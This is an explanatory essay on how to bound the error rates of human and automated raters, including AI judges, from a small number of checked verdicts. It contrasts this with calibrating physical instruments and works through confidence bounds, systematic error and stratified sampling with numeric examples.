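# Bounding the error rate of human or automated raters from few checked cases

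## What is being bounded, and from what evidence

A rater is a person or an automated system that looks at cases and gives a verdict on each, usually pass or fail. Teachers mark exams, inspectors reject faulty parts, radiologists report scans as clear or abnormal, and language models now mark the output of other language models. A rater's error rate is the share of its verdicts, over a stated population of cases, that are wrong. Checking a verdict requires a more reliable but slower way of finding the right answer, so an auditor, meaning whoever checks the rater, typically verifies only a few dozen or a few hundred verdicts out of many thousands and draws conclusions about the rest. Auditors usually do this with a confidence bound, which is a limit on the error rate, such as "at most 14%", calculated by a rule that gives a true limit at least 95% of the time in the long run.

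Suppose a language model has answered 10,000 questions. A second model, the judge, passes 8,000 of the answers and fails 2,000. Experts have time to check 200 of these verdicts. For each one, they decide for themselves whether the answer was good or bad. The auditor treats their decision, called the reference answer, as correct, though it may itself be wrong, which is a separate problem. A case with a reference answer is a checked case, and researchers who study AI judges call a collection of checked cases a calibration set. The auditor wants to know how much the 200 checked cases can establish about all 10,000 verdicts.

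### Who has this problem

Real audits run at about this scale. *SALUS* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for wrong annotations in benchmarks for turning plain-language questions into database queries. To learn how often the system's flags were right, the researchers labelled a random sample of 200 tasks by hand for each benchmark version. For one version of the BIRD benchmark, they estimated that 39% of the annotations were wrong, with a 95% interval from 33% to 45%. People who evaluate AI models must constantly rely on samples like this, because they now test models at scales that make it impractical for humans to verify every output (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

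The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to publish, in the words of the European Commission, "the accuracy and rate of error of their automated content moderation systems". Companies cannot get these figures from their own logs, because counts of removals and appeals only describe what a system did. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that only human judgement on individual posts can show whether the system did the right thing.

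Courts want to know how often a firearms examiner wrongly ties a bullet to a gun, and hospitals want to know how often a tired junior doctor misreads a scan at night. In the hospital case, it is easy to mistake a second opinion for a reference answer. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 examinations and disagreed with the residents' reports on 144 (14.5%), though only 18 of the disagreements were major. The residents' error rate is 14.5% only if the consultants were right each time. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy, which is a disagreement between two readings, from an error, which is a reading that is wrong against an appropriate reference standard.

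### Four measures of error

Nobody in the running example knows the truth about all 10,000 answers. Suppose, though, that it looked like this:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Judge fails | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

The judge has made 1,000 mistakes: it passed 400 bad answers and failed 600 good ones. Four different rates describe them.

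- The error rate is the share of all verdicts that are wrong: 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%.
- The false-pass rate is the share of bad answers that the judge passes: 400 of 1,800, or 22%.
- The false-fail rate is the share of good answers that the judge fails: 600 of 8,200, or 7.3%.
- The share of passes that are wrong is 400 of 8,000, or 5%.

The 22% and the 5% come from the same 400 answers. The 5% matters to someone about to use a passed answer, while the 22% matters to someone who wants to know whether the judge can catch bad work. The 5% also depends heavily on what share of the answers are bad. If the answering model got worse, so that half of its answers were bad, and the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates stayed the same, about 19% of the judge's passes would be wrong.

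The names of these rates vary between fields, which causes confusion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge's sensitivity as the probability that it accepts a correct answer and its specificity as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The false-fail rate is then one minus sensitivity, and the false-pass rate is one minus specificity. These definitions treat a correct answer as the "positive", whereas doctors usually treat disease as the "positive". In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, AI software missed 4.09% of the bleeds and raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without one. If "pass" means that a scan is clear, the software's false-pass rate was 4.09%, but a radiologist would call the 12.65% its false-positive rate. For an AI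 judge, "false positive" normally means a false pass, a bad answer that the judge accepted.

A rater can be close to useless without its overall error rate showing it. A judge that passed all 10,000 answers without reading them would be wrong on only 18% of them, but its false-pass rate would be 100%. Real judges can also lean towards passing answers. When Choi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.5 mark other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, its verdicts were right 70% of the time. It passed 84% of the correct answers, but also 40% of the incorrect ones.

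Content moderation is a more extreme case because most posts break no rules. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that large platforms reported about their own automated moderation for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall (the share of violating posts that the system catches) of 0.52. YouTube reported 0.9892 and 0.0015 for user content. Taken at face value, these figures mean that YouTube's system missed 99.85% of the violating posts but judged almost 99% of all posts correctly, which is possible if only about 1% of the posts broke the rules. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that plain accuracy is unsuitable when one class is much more common than the other. They add that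 the law does not specify which reference answers or which set of posts a platform should measure against.

The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out in the overall pass rate. The judge in the table passes 80% of the answers, close to the 82% that are good, even though one in ten of its verdicts is wrong.

### From an observed share to a confidence bound

If the experts pick their 200 cases at random and the table is right, they should expect about 20 wrong verdicts, or 10%. A random 200 will contain between 12 and 28 errors about 95% of the time, so the observed error rate can easily be 6% or 14% even if the audit was done properly. The false-pass rate is much harder to estimate precisely, because only about 36 of the 200 answers will be bad. The judge will have passed 8 of those on average, but it could plausibly have passed 3 or 13, which would put the observed false-pass rate at 8%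 or 36%.

The auditor has to reason in the other direction, from the observed share of errors to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. In the simplest case, a rater makes no errors in 30 random checks. A rater that errs on 5% of cases would still have about a 21% chance of doing this, so the result is weak evidence against a 5% error rate. At a true rate of about 9.5%, the chance falls to 5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 9.5% and every rate below that remains open. The same arithmetic applies to surgeons who have yet to see a particular disaster. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero.

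The 9.5% is not an estimate. The rater may err once in a thousand cases, and 30 checks could hardly tell.

The "95%" describes the procedure used to calculate a bound, an interpretation that comes from Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who worked out the theory in the 1930s. An auditor who uses a valid 95% rule to bound the error rates of a thousand raters can expect at least about 950 of the bounds to be correct. Statisticians call this share the method's coverage. It is not the probability that this particular rater errs on less than 9.5% of cases. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call that misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and quote Neyman rejecting it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read these statistics, found misunderstandings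 in every population studied, including people with long experience.

The difference can matter a good deal in an audit. Suppose an auditor gives 30 random checks to each of 10,000 raters, of whom 9,900 err on 15% of cases and 100 err on 2%. A 15% rater makes no errors in 30 checks about 0.8% of the time, which gives roughly 76 clean records. A 2% rater does so about 55% of the time, which gives another 55. So more than half of the raters with a clean record and a bound of 9.5% actually err on 15% of cases. The guarantee still holds, because fewer than 5% of the bounds across all 10,000 raters are too low, but the failures are concentrated among the raters with the best-looking results. To state a probability for one particular rater, the auditor also needs an assumption about how common good and bad raters were before the checks. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*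 (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that such an assumption, called a prior distribution, leads to a different kind of interval, known as a Bayesian or credible interval.

Morey and colleagues conclude that confidence intervals are a poor basis for reasoning from data. This criticism matters less for an auditor than for a scientist. Neyman meant his intervals as a guide to action. The user acts as if the true value lies inside the interval, and the theory limits how often that policy goes wrong. This is roughly what a company wants when it screens many raters by one fixed rule. But a company that has a single rater, and good reason to suspect it, also wants to draw a conclusion about that particular rater, which a limit on the policy's error rate doesn't provide.

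### Sampling error and systematic error

The scatter between 6% and 14% is sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which answers happen to be checked. Quadrupling the number of checks halves it. With 800 random checks instead of 200, the observed error rate in the running example would usually fall between 8% and 12%. Only checks against reference answers help. The company could run its judge on another million answers for little money and learn the judge's pass rate almost exactly, but Choi and colleagues show that extra automated verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty from having few human-checked ones.

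Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, and more checks do not reduce it. Suppose the judge errs on 4% of the easier half of the answers and 16% of the harder half, or 10% overall, but the experts check only answers from the easier half. With 200 checks, they will usually find an error rate between 1% and 7%. With 2,000, they will usually find one between 3% and 5%. The larger audit narrows the range around 4%, although the true rate is 10%. Reference answers biased towards the judge's mistakes also cause systematic error, as does a change in the judge since the audit.

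This is why the random draw matters so much. Choi and colleagues work out what checked cases establish without any assumption about how they were chosen. By their reasoning, if an audit checks 200 of 10,000 verdicts and finds 20 errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2%, because the other 9,800 verdicts could all be right or all be wrong. Any narrower range depends on how the auditor selected the cases. Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct, including random selection, and that such assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) places a similar condition on its own results, which extend beyond the exam questions it tested only if those questions are representative of some broader population.

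Appeals against content moderation are plentiful, but they are not a random sample of moderation decisions. Davy reports that in late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million, while the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Some of the new removals were evidently mistakes. However many appeals there are, we cannot work out from them what share of removals were mistakes, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and some groups are more likely to appeal than others.

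In forensic science, the problem is often the choice of test items. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, noted that the upper bound a study can support on the error rate depends on the number of examiners and problems. That bound accounts only for sampling error. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that firearms examiners generally have error rates of 1% or less on tests from one large commercial provider, whose president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023 the same provider sent out a set in which three of the bullets came from a single gun that had not fired the sample, and examiners declared a match in 19.2% of those comparisons. Neither figure is the error rate in casework. If the usual test bullets are easier than those from crime scenes, adding examiners would only give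 a more precise estimate of the error rate on easy bullets.

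## How checking a rater differs from calibrating a physical instrument

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with reference standards of known value. Like an auditor checking a rater against a more trustworthy source, a laboratory makes a limited number of comparisons, and people then rely on the instrument for everything else. But a laboratory can establish what a weighing machine reads at 60 kg to within 0.03% after a few dozen readings, while an auditor who has checked 200 verdicts still has a range for the error rate that is several percentage points wide. Calibration works so well because of conditions that raters only partly meet.

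### Calibrating a weighing machine

The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Guidelines on the Evaluation and Expression of Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) work through an example with an electronic weighing machine that displays up to 60 kg in steps of 0.01 kg. When a technician loads it with standard weights totalling 60 kg, it shows 59.99 kg.

The technician can trust the weights because of a chain of comparisons. In an example from NIST, the US national measurement institute, an instrument company sends its reference standard to NIST, which returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses that reference to maintain a working standard, calibrates customers' instruments against the working standard, and takes those instruments back for recalibration after a suitable interval. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, call a result traceable if a documented,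 unbroken chain like this connects it to a stated reference. Each link adds some uncertainty. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) point out in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that traceability alone does not make a result good enough for a particular purpose, because the accumulated uncertainty may still be too large.

To judge how far to trust the 59.99, the technician draws up an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could have shifted the reading and by how much. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) gives the international rules for these budgets. It comes from JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, and metrologists call it the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. The technician expresses each item as a standard deviation, called its standard uncertainty. A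 Type A evaluation gets this figure from the statistics of repeated readings, while a Type B evaluation gets it from anything else, such as a certificate or a manufacturer's specification.

| Source of uncertainty | What the laboratory knows | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the standard weights | Within 1.8 g, at 95% confidence | 0.9 g |
| Change in the weights since their certificate | Within 0.3 g | 0.17 g |
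| Display moves in 10 g steps | Within 5 g | 2.9 g |
| Buoyancy of the air | Within 0.55 g | 0.32 g |
| Scatter between repeated readings | Standard deviation of 10 g | 10 g |

The certificate's 95% limit is about two standard deviations, so the technician halves it. For the next three items, the laboratory knows only the limits and treats every value between them as equally likely, so the technician divides half the distance between the limits by √3. The items are independent, so the technician combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 10.5 g. Doubling that gives a range with roughly 95% confidence, and the Singapore Accreditation Council reports the reading as 59.99 kg, plus or minus 0.02 kg.

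Almost all of this uncertainty is scatter between readings. If the technician weighed the load ten times and averaged the readings, the 10 g would shrink to 3.2 g and the final figure to about ±9 g. A hundred weighings would reduce it only to about ±6 g, because averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the coarse display and the other items. A budget is useful partly because it shows where more work would make little difference.

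### Why calibration gives such tight results

Weighing a load again takes little effort, and averaging the readings removes the scatter. This leaves a steady offset, which the standard weights reveal. An AI rater can also judge the same case many times with little effort, but its repeated verdicts converge on the one it tends to give, whether or not that is correct. If a judge is right 60% of the time about a particular answer, the majority of five independent verdicts will be right 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%.

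Independent repeat measurements are harder to get from a human rater than from a physical instrument. A teacher who marks the same essay twice in a week may remember the first mark. Waiting several months makes this less likely, but by then the teacher may have become stricter.

The standard weights are more than ten times as accurate as the machine, so replacing them with perfect weights would reduce the combined uncertainty by less than 1%. Reference answers are seldom that much more accurate than the verdicts they are used to check. If a rater is wrong on 5% of cases and the experts are independently wrong on 3%, the two will disagree on 7.7%, and an auditor who treats the experts as infallible will overstate the rater's error rate by about half. There are exceptions, such as arithmetic, where a program can reliably establish the right answer. But national laboratories keep no reference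 standards for essay quality or hatefulness, so the chain of comparisons for a rater usually ends with whichever experts the auditor could get.

Calibration also gives corrections at values that nobody tested. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory compares a thermometer with known temperatures at 11 points between 21 °C and 27 °C. The thermometer reads about 0.16 °C to 0.17 °C too high at every point, and the error changes slightly with temperature. A straight line fitted to the 11 errors gives the correction at 24 °C with a standard uncertainty of about 0.001 °C. Even at 30 °C, outside the tested range, the standard uncertainty is only 0.004 °C.

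Eleven checked verdicts would establish far less. If all 11 were right, the 95% upper bound on the rater's error rate would still be about 24%. One reason is that each comparison shows how far off the thermometer is, while a checked verdict is only right or wrong. The other is that a thermometer's error varies smoothly with temperature, so the results at 23 °C and 25 °C together settle the error at 24 °C. Exam answers and social media posts have no such scale, and a rater's performance on one kind of case can be a poor guide even to closely related kinds. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on several benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the judge should match human preferences between two chatbot answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better.

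An auditor can't assume that a rater responds smoothly, as a thermometer does, and so relies on random sampling. A thermometer's owner can use its calibration certificate to correct the next reading, but an audit gives only an average error rate over a population of cases, so the rater's owner still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

Finally, physicists know what disturbs their instruments. In an example from the Singapore Accreditation Council, a 300 mm rod grows by about 0.003 mm for each degree of warming. The laboratory measures the rod's temperature, corrects the length to what it would be at 20 °C, and adds a small item to its uncertainty budget because the temperature isn't known exactly. Raters are also open to disturbance. Human markers get tired, and AI judges comparing two answers can be swayed by their order, length or formatting. But no theory lists all these influences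 or predicts their size.

An auditor can handle answer order much as a laboratory handles temperature, because it is easy to show the judge both orders. When Norman and colleagues did this on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points from an even split.

A judge's preference for length is much harder to measure. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using the usual statistical model of paired comparisons. Let θ be an answer's real quality, x its length, and c the strength of the judge's preference for length. The judge's choices depend only on the total, θ + cx. Now add some amount δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. Every total stays the same, so the judge would make the same choices. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts whether long answers win because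 they are better or because the judge prefers long answers. More verdicts don't help. On 48 sets of real judgements, the researchers found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information for separating quality from the preference for length.

A physicist can measure how heat affects a rod by heating it and measuring it again. Xu and colleagues measured a judge's length bias in a similar way, by giving the judge the same content in a short and a long version. A small set of trusted labels also showed whether a given correction brought the judge's ratings closer to the truth.

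Comparing answers with equal content can give a very different result from correlating a model's verdicts with answer length. When the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version in every pair. Norman and colleagues correlated the same model's verdicts with the lengths of ordinary answers, found a correlation of only 0.01, and concluded that length bias was small. It may have been small on those answers, but such a correlation mixes length with quality, so it is weak evidence that the model ignores length.

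### Pass/fail gauges

Some factory instruments report only pass or fail, so they fall between a weighing machine and a rater. Severn, Steiner and MacKay (2016), in *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems*, consider an automated gauge for camshafts, the shafts that open and close an engine's valves. The gauge measures 72 characteristics and fails the part if any of them is out of specification. A high-precision measuring machine can establish whether a camshaft is actually within specification, but it is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted to know how few camshafts it would have to examine to assess the gauge.

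They took a real factory setting but constructed the data themselves to be realistic. The gauge tests 500 camshafts five times each, with these results:

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of camshafts | 29 | 9 | 7 | 33 | 132 | 290 |

The precision machine then checks only the 40 camshafts that passed two or three times. All 33 with three passes are good, while the seven with two passes are a mix of good and bad.

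A statistical model that treats each camshaft's true state as an unknown can estimate the gauge's error rates from the 2,500 readings alone, but it gives a false-pass rate of 6.6% with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, which is nearly worthless. Adding the 40 checks changes the estimate to 9.0% and cuts the standard error to 2.4 points. If the factory instead gauged every camshaft once and sent all 500 to the precision machine, the false-pass rate would be based on single readings of only about 43 bad camshafts, and its standard error would be about 4.4 points. The plan with 40 checks does better because it gauges each bad camshaft five times.

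Suppose that 8.6% of camshafts are bad and the gauge errs 9% of the time on good and bad ones alike, which is close to the researchers' estimates. A bad camshaft would pass all five times only about six times in a million, so one that does is almost certainly good, and checking it would teach the factory almost nothing. A camshaft with three passes has about a 1% chance of being bad, while one with two passes has a 49% chance. The repeated readings are therefore enough to classify nearly all the camshafts, and the factory needs the precision machine only for those in the middle group that remain in real doubt.

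Severn and colleagues allow the error probability to differ from part to part, and the plan still works. Across 32 combinations of plausible values, it improved the false-pass estimate on average 97% as much as checking every part would have, while checking only about 9% to 15% of the parts.

All of this depends on the gauge failing bad parts at least some of the time. The researchers found that their rule of checking the middle groups has an exception when error probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, so that the gauge is almost always right or almost always wrong about a given part. They thought this unrealistic. That is a reasonable view for a gauge, because a badly wrong camshaft fails every time and most mistakes happen when a dimension is close to its limit, where small fluctuations can push the reading to either side.

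Checking only the cases that get mixed verdicts on repeated trials is less reasonable for a rater than for a physical instrument. Suppose a judge marks 500 answers, 50 of them bad, five times each. It passes all 450 good answers every time, fails 40 of the bad ones every time, and passes the other 10 every time, perhaps because they contain a misconception that the judge shares. Its false-pass rate is 20%, but repeating the trials doesn't reveal this because no answer gets mixed verdicts.

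The plan Severn and colleagues finally recommend includes five randomly chosen parts from each of the outer groups, mainly because their estimates were sometimes inaccurate without them. In this example, that would mean checking five of the 460 answers that always passed, which would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 10 bad answers.

### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

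Metrologists distinguish repeatability, the agreement between readings taken under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement between readings when the operator, instrument or laboratory changes. For raters, repeatability corresponds to whether a rater agrees with itself, and reproducibility to whether different raters agree.

AI judges vary widely in how often they change their verdicts when given the same input again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs. It set their temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, a setting many people assume makes the output repeatable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where judges compare chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The flips were concentrated on close calls. On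 the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time.

Judges running at higher temperatures are usually less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes tests of two small OpenAI models on 29 tasks at a temperature of one. Both flipped about 14% of their verdicts on average, but their verdicts never changed on many tasks and were nearly random on others. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. Stability also depended on the criterion. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent, compared with human evaluators, when rating summaries for coherence, but very inconsistent when rating them for fluency.

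Up to a point, this resembles the camshaft gauge, with many stable verdicts and a group of doubtful ones. But the stable verdicts are often wrong. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time but chose the correct answer only 64.5% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. A judge that almost always repeats its verdict and is wrong on more than a third of cases must be repeating nearly all of its mistakes, a pattern that seemed unrealistic for a gauge.

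Stronger judges make fewer mistakes. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.4% of the time on JudgeBench. But a more stable judge is not necessarily more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate on JudgeBench, at 83.1% and 83.8%, although Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped its verdicts nearly 40 times as often on Arena-Hard. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but the two judges' repeatability was almost no guide to which was more often right. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always preferred the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

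People make both kinds of mistake too. Asking the same person to look again finds slips but not misunderstandings. A radiologist who overlooks a fracture at the end of a night shift may well see it the next morning, but one who never learned what that type of fracture looks like will miss it both times.

A second rater can expose some of these stable mistakes. Ayyagari took 15 pairs of AI models where there was good reason to expect one to beat the other. In 12 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the expected winner ahead on every run. The result held for only eight once the other judges had voted. If two raters disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, since models often learn from similar data and colleagues often have the same training.

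Having a rater judge the same case several times therefore helps find doubtful cases, but it cannot replace checking the cases that the rater judges consistently. Those are most of the cases, and for some raters they contain most of the errors.

### Proposals to bring metrology to AI

Many researchers want people who evaluate AI to adopt the methods of metrology. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up after a meeting of more than 100 AI safety specialists, says that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It expresses the hope that better metrology would allow fairer comparisons between systems and reduce the need for large safety margins. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), some of them staff of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, see metrology as a foundation for combining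 random and systematic errors into one statement of uncertainty. They also argue that fixed benchmarks miss much of what happens when people use a system, which better statistics alone would not fix.

The best argument for the proposal is that even a partial budget can change what an evaluator does. Ayyagari found that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on a ten-model leaderboard were too small to distinguish from noise. Most of that noise came from the limited set of prompts rather than the judge's changing verdicts, so an evaluator who wanted a clearer ranking should add prompts before adding runs. Ayyagari still recommends at least five runs, and results from more than one judge, so that readers can see how unstable the verdicts are.

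The same method works for an audit. Suppose experts disagree with a judge on 24 of 200 random verdicts, or 12%, and the auditor believes the experts are themselves wrong on 0% to 6% of cases, independently of the judge. Using the midpoint of 3%, the judge's estimated error rate is about 9.6%. The random choice of cases contributes a standard uncertainty of 2.4 percentage points, and doubt about the experts contributes about 1.5. Combined, these give a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points, so the estimate is roughly 9.6% ± 5.7 points (two standard uncertainties). The range would narrow to about ±3.4 points with 2,000 checks, but only to about ±3 with unlimited checks, because the doubt about the experts would remain.

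This is clearly better than reporting 12% and ignoring the experts' mistakes. But the range of 0% to 6% may be the auditor's guess, with nothing like the certificate that supports a weight's stated value. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an answer that fools the judge may well fool the experts. Writing such a guess into a budget usefully makes it visible, but can also make the total look more scientific than it is.

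JCGM limits its guide mainly to well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value, and explains that the definition must be as detailed as the required accuracy demands. Measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires stating the temperature, but measuring it to the nearest millimetre does not. An error rate likewise has a definite value only for a stated population of cases. A laboratory that knows the bar's length at 25 °C can calculate its length at 20 °C from steel's known coefficient of expansion, but nobody has a coefficient that converts a judge's error rate on exam questions into its error rate on customer complaints.

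## Choosing which error rate to bound and which cases to check

Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to decide which error rate to bound and over which cases. Both choices depend on how the result will be used.

A company that publishes every answer its judge passes needs to know the share of passes that are wrong, because those are the mistakes its customers will see. If it plans to use the judge on a weaker model next month, the false-pass rate is a better guide. An exam board worried about appeals cares most about the false-fail rate. The overall error rate is the right measure only if a false pass and a false fail do about the same harm, which is unusual. *Assessing binary measurement systems and inspection protocols utilizing follow-up data* (Steiner, Lu and Mackay, 2016) describes an electronics factory where a bad component that passes inspection can ruin a whole assembled device,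 while failing a good component wastes only the component or an operator's time.

The choice of population matters just as much, because "the judge's error rate" could mean its rate on these 10,000 answers, on everything it marks this year, or on the medical questions alone. An audit large enough to bound the overall rate can be far too small to bound the rate in each category. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) validated an AI judge on 200 human-checked responses to AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and cautions that most of the benchmark's categories had too few checked responses for separate estimates. If 200 checks are split equally across 20 categories, each category gets ten, and ten checks without an error give an upper bound of 26%.

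### When bad cases are rare

Suppose that 1% of cases are bad and an auditor checks 300 verdicts at random. The sample will contain three bad cases on average, and there is a 5% chance that it will contain none. Even if the rater failed all three, the 95% upper bound on its false-pass rate would be 63%. To lower that bound to 5%, the rater would have to fail 59 bad cases out of 59, and finding that many would take about 5,900 random checks.

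If the 300 checks turn up no mistakes, they show that the overall error rate is below about 1%. That is not impressive, because a rater that passed everything would have an error rate of exactly 1%.

Something close to this happened in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), which asked three AI models to validate a grammar benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences, one labelled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and the labels on 19 pairs (5.5%) were doubtful because no more than half of the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. When the AI models chose between the sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while one person caught 47%. A validator that endorsed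 every label without reading the sentences would have agreed with the human majority about 94.5% of the time.

Tang and Qu had planned to test whether the best AI validator was worse than a panel of three people at finding doubtful labels. It scored lower, but with only 19 such labels the difference could have been due to chance.

They had more success showing that the AI validators' mistakes were not random. They tested ten open language models on English and Quebec French pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the main AI validator wrongly flagged than on those it accepted. Using that validator to clean the benchmark would therefore remove good questions that language models tend to get wrong, which would raise the models' scores.

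An auditor can get more bad cases by planting some, such as correct answers with an error inserted. The measured false-pass rate then applies to planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Similarly, test bullets may be easier to match than bullets from crime scenes.

### Sampling by verdict

In a simple random sample, every verdict has the same chance of being checked, and the share of errors in the sample estimates the overall error rate directly. Because the auditor already knows which verdicts are passes and which are fails, they can instead decide how many of each to check. This is called stratified sampling, and the two groups are called strata.

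In the running example, suppose the experts check 150 random passes and 50 random fails.

| | All verdicts | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 8,000 | 150 | 6 (4%) | 320 |
| Fails | 2,000 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 400 |

The estimate is 720 wrong verdicts out of 10,000, or 7.2%. Dividing the 16 errors by the 200 checks would give 8%, which is too high because fails make up a quarter of the sample but only a fifth of the verdicts.

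To write this as a formula, let W₁ and W₂ be the shares of all verdicts that are passes and fails (0.8 and 0.2), let p₁ and p₂ be the shares found wrong in each sample, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers checked. Then:

estimated error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

The error rate in a random sample of passes equals, on average, the error rate among all passes. The same is true of fails, so the weighted sum of the two rates is also right on average, however the auditor divides the checks between passes and fails.

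The variance takes three steps. A single random check of a pass finds an error with probability p₁, so its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). Averaging n₁ checks divides the variance by n₁, and multiplying the average by W₁ multiplies it by W₁². The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

With the numbers above, the variance is 0.000164 + 0.000128 = 0.000292. The standard error is its square root, about 1.7 percentage points, so the auditor can report roughly 7.2% ± 3.4 points. The judge's true error rate in this example is 10%, so the estimate is low by chance, but the range still includes the true rate.

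The same table gives the other two rates. The judge passed an estimated 320 bad answers and correctly failed 2,000 − 400 = 1,600, so its false-pass rate is 320/1,920, or 16.7%. It failed 400 good answers and correctly passed 7,680, so its false-fail rate is 400/8,080, or 5.0%.

The false-pass rate is far less certain than the overall error rate because it depends heavily on the six wrong passes. If the experts had found three, the estimate would have been 9%, and if they had found ten, 25%. To get a standard error, let r be the ratio of bad answers passed to bad answers failed, which is 0.2 here. Its relative variance is approximately

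(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + p₂/(n₂(1 − p₂)) = 0.160 + 0.005

so r is uncertain by about 41% of its own value. The false-pass rate is r/(1 + r), and small changes in r move it by 1/(1 + r)² as much. Its standard error is therefore 0.41 × 0.2/1.44, or about 5.6 points. The same reasoning gives 1.3 points for the false-fail rate.

Almost all of the 0.165 comes from the passes, so an auditor who wants the false-pass rate should check more of them. The best way to divide 200 checks depends on which rate the auditor wants. These figures use the judge's true error shares, 5% of passes and 30% of fails:

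| Rate to estimate | Passes to check | Fails to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passes that are wrong | 200 | 0 |
| False-pass rate | 174 | 26 |
| Overall error rate | 131 | 69 |
| False-fail rate | 26 | 174 |

The row for the overall error rate follows a rule that Neyman published in 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. An auditor has to guess the standard deviations in advance, but a moderately wrong guess raises the standard error only slightly. For the overall error rate, the 150–50 split has a true standard error of 1.93 points, against 1.88 for the best split and 2.12 for a simple random sample.

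### Sampling by confidence

Many AI judges can also give a confidence level with each verdict, which an auditor can use to form strata in the same way. Choi and colleagues point out that these confidence levels don't have to be accurate, because they only sort the cases into groups. If they sort the cases badly, the auditor gains little precision, but the estimate is still right on average.

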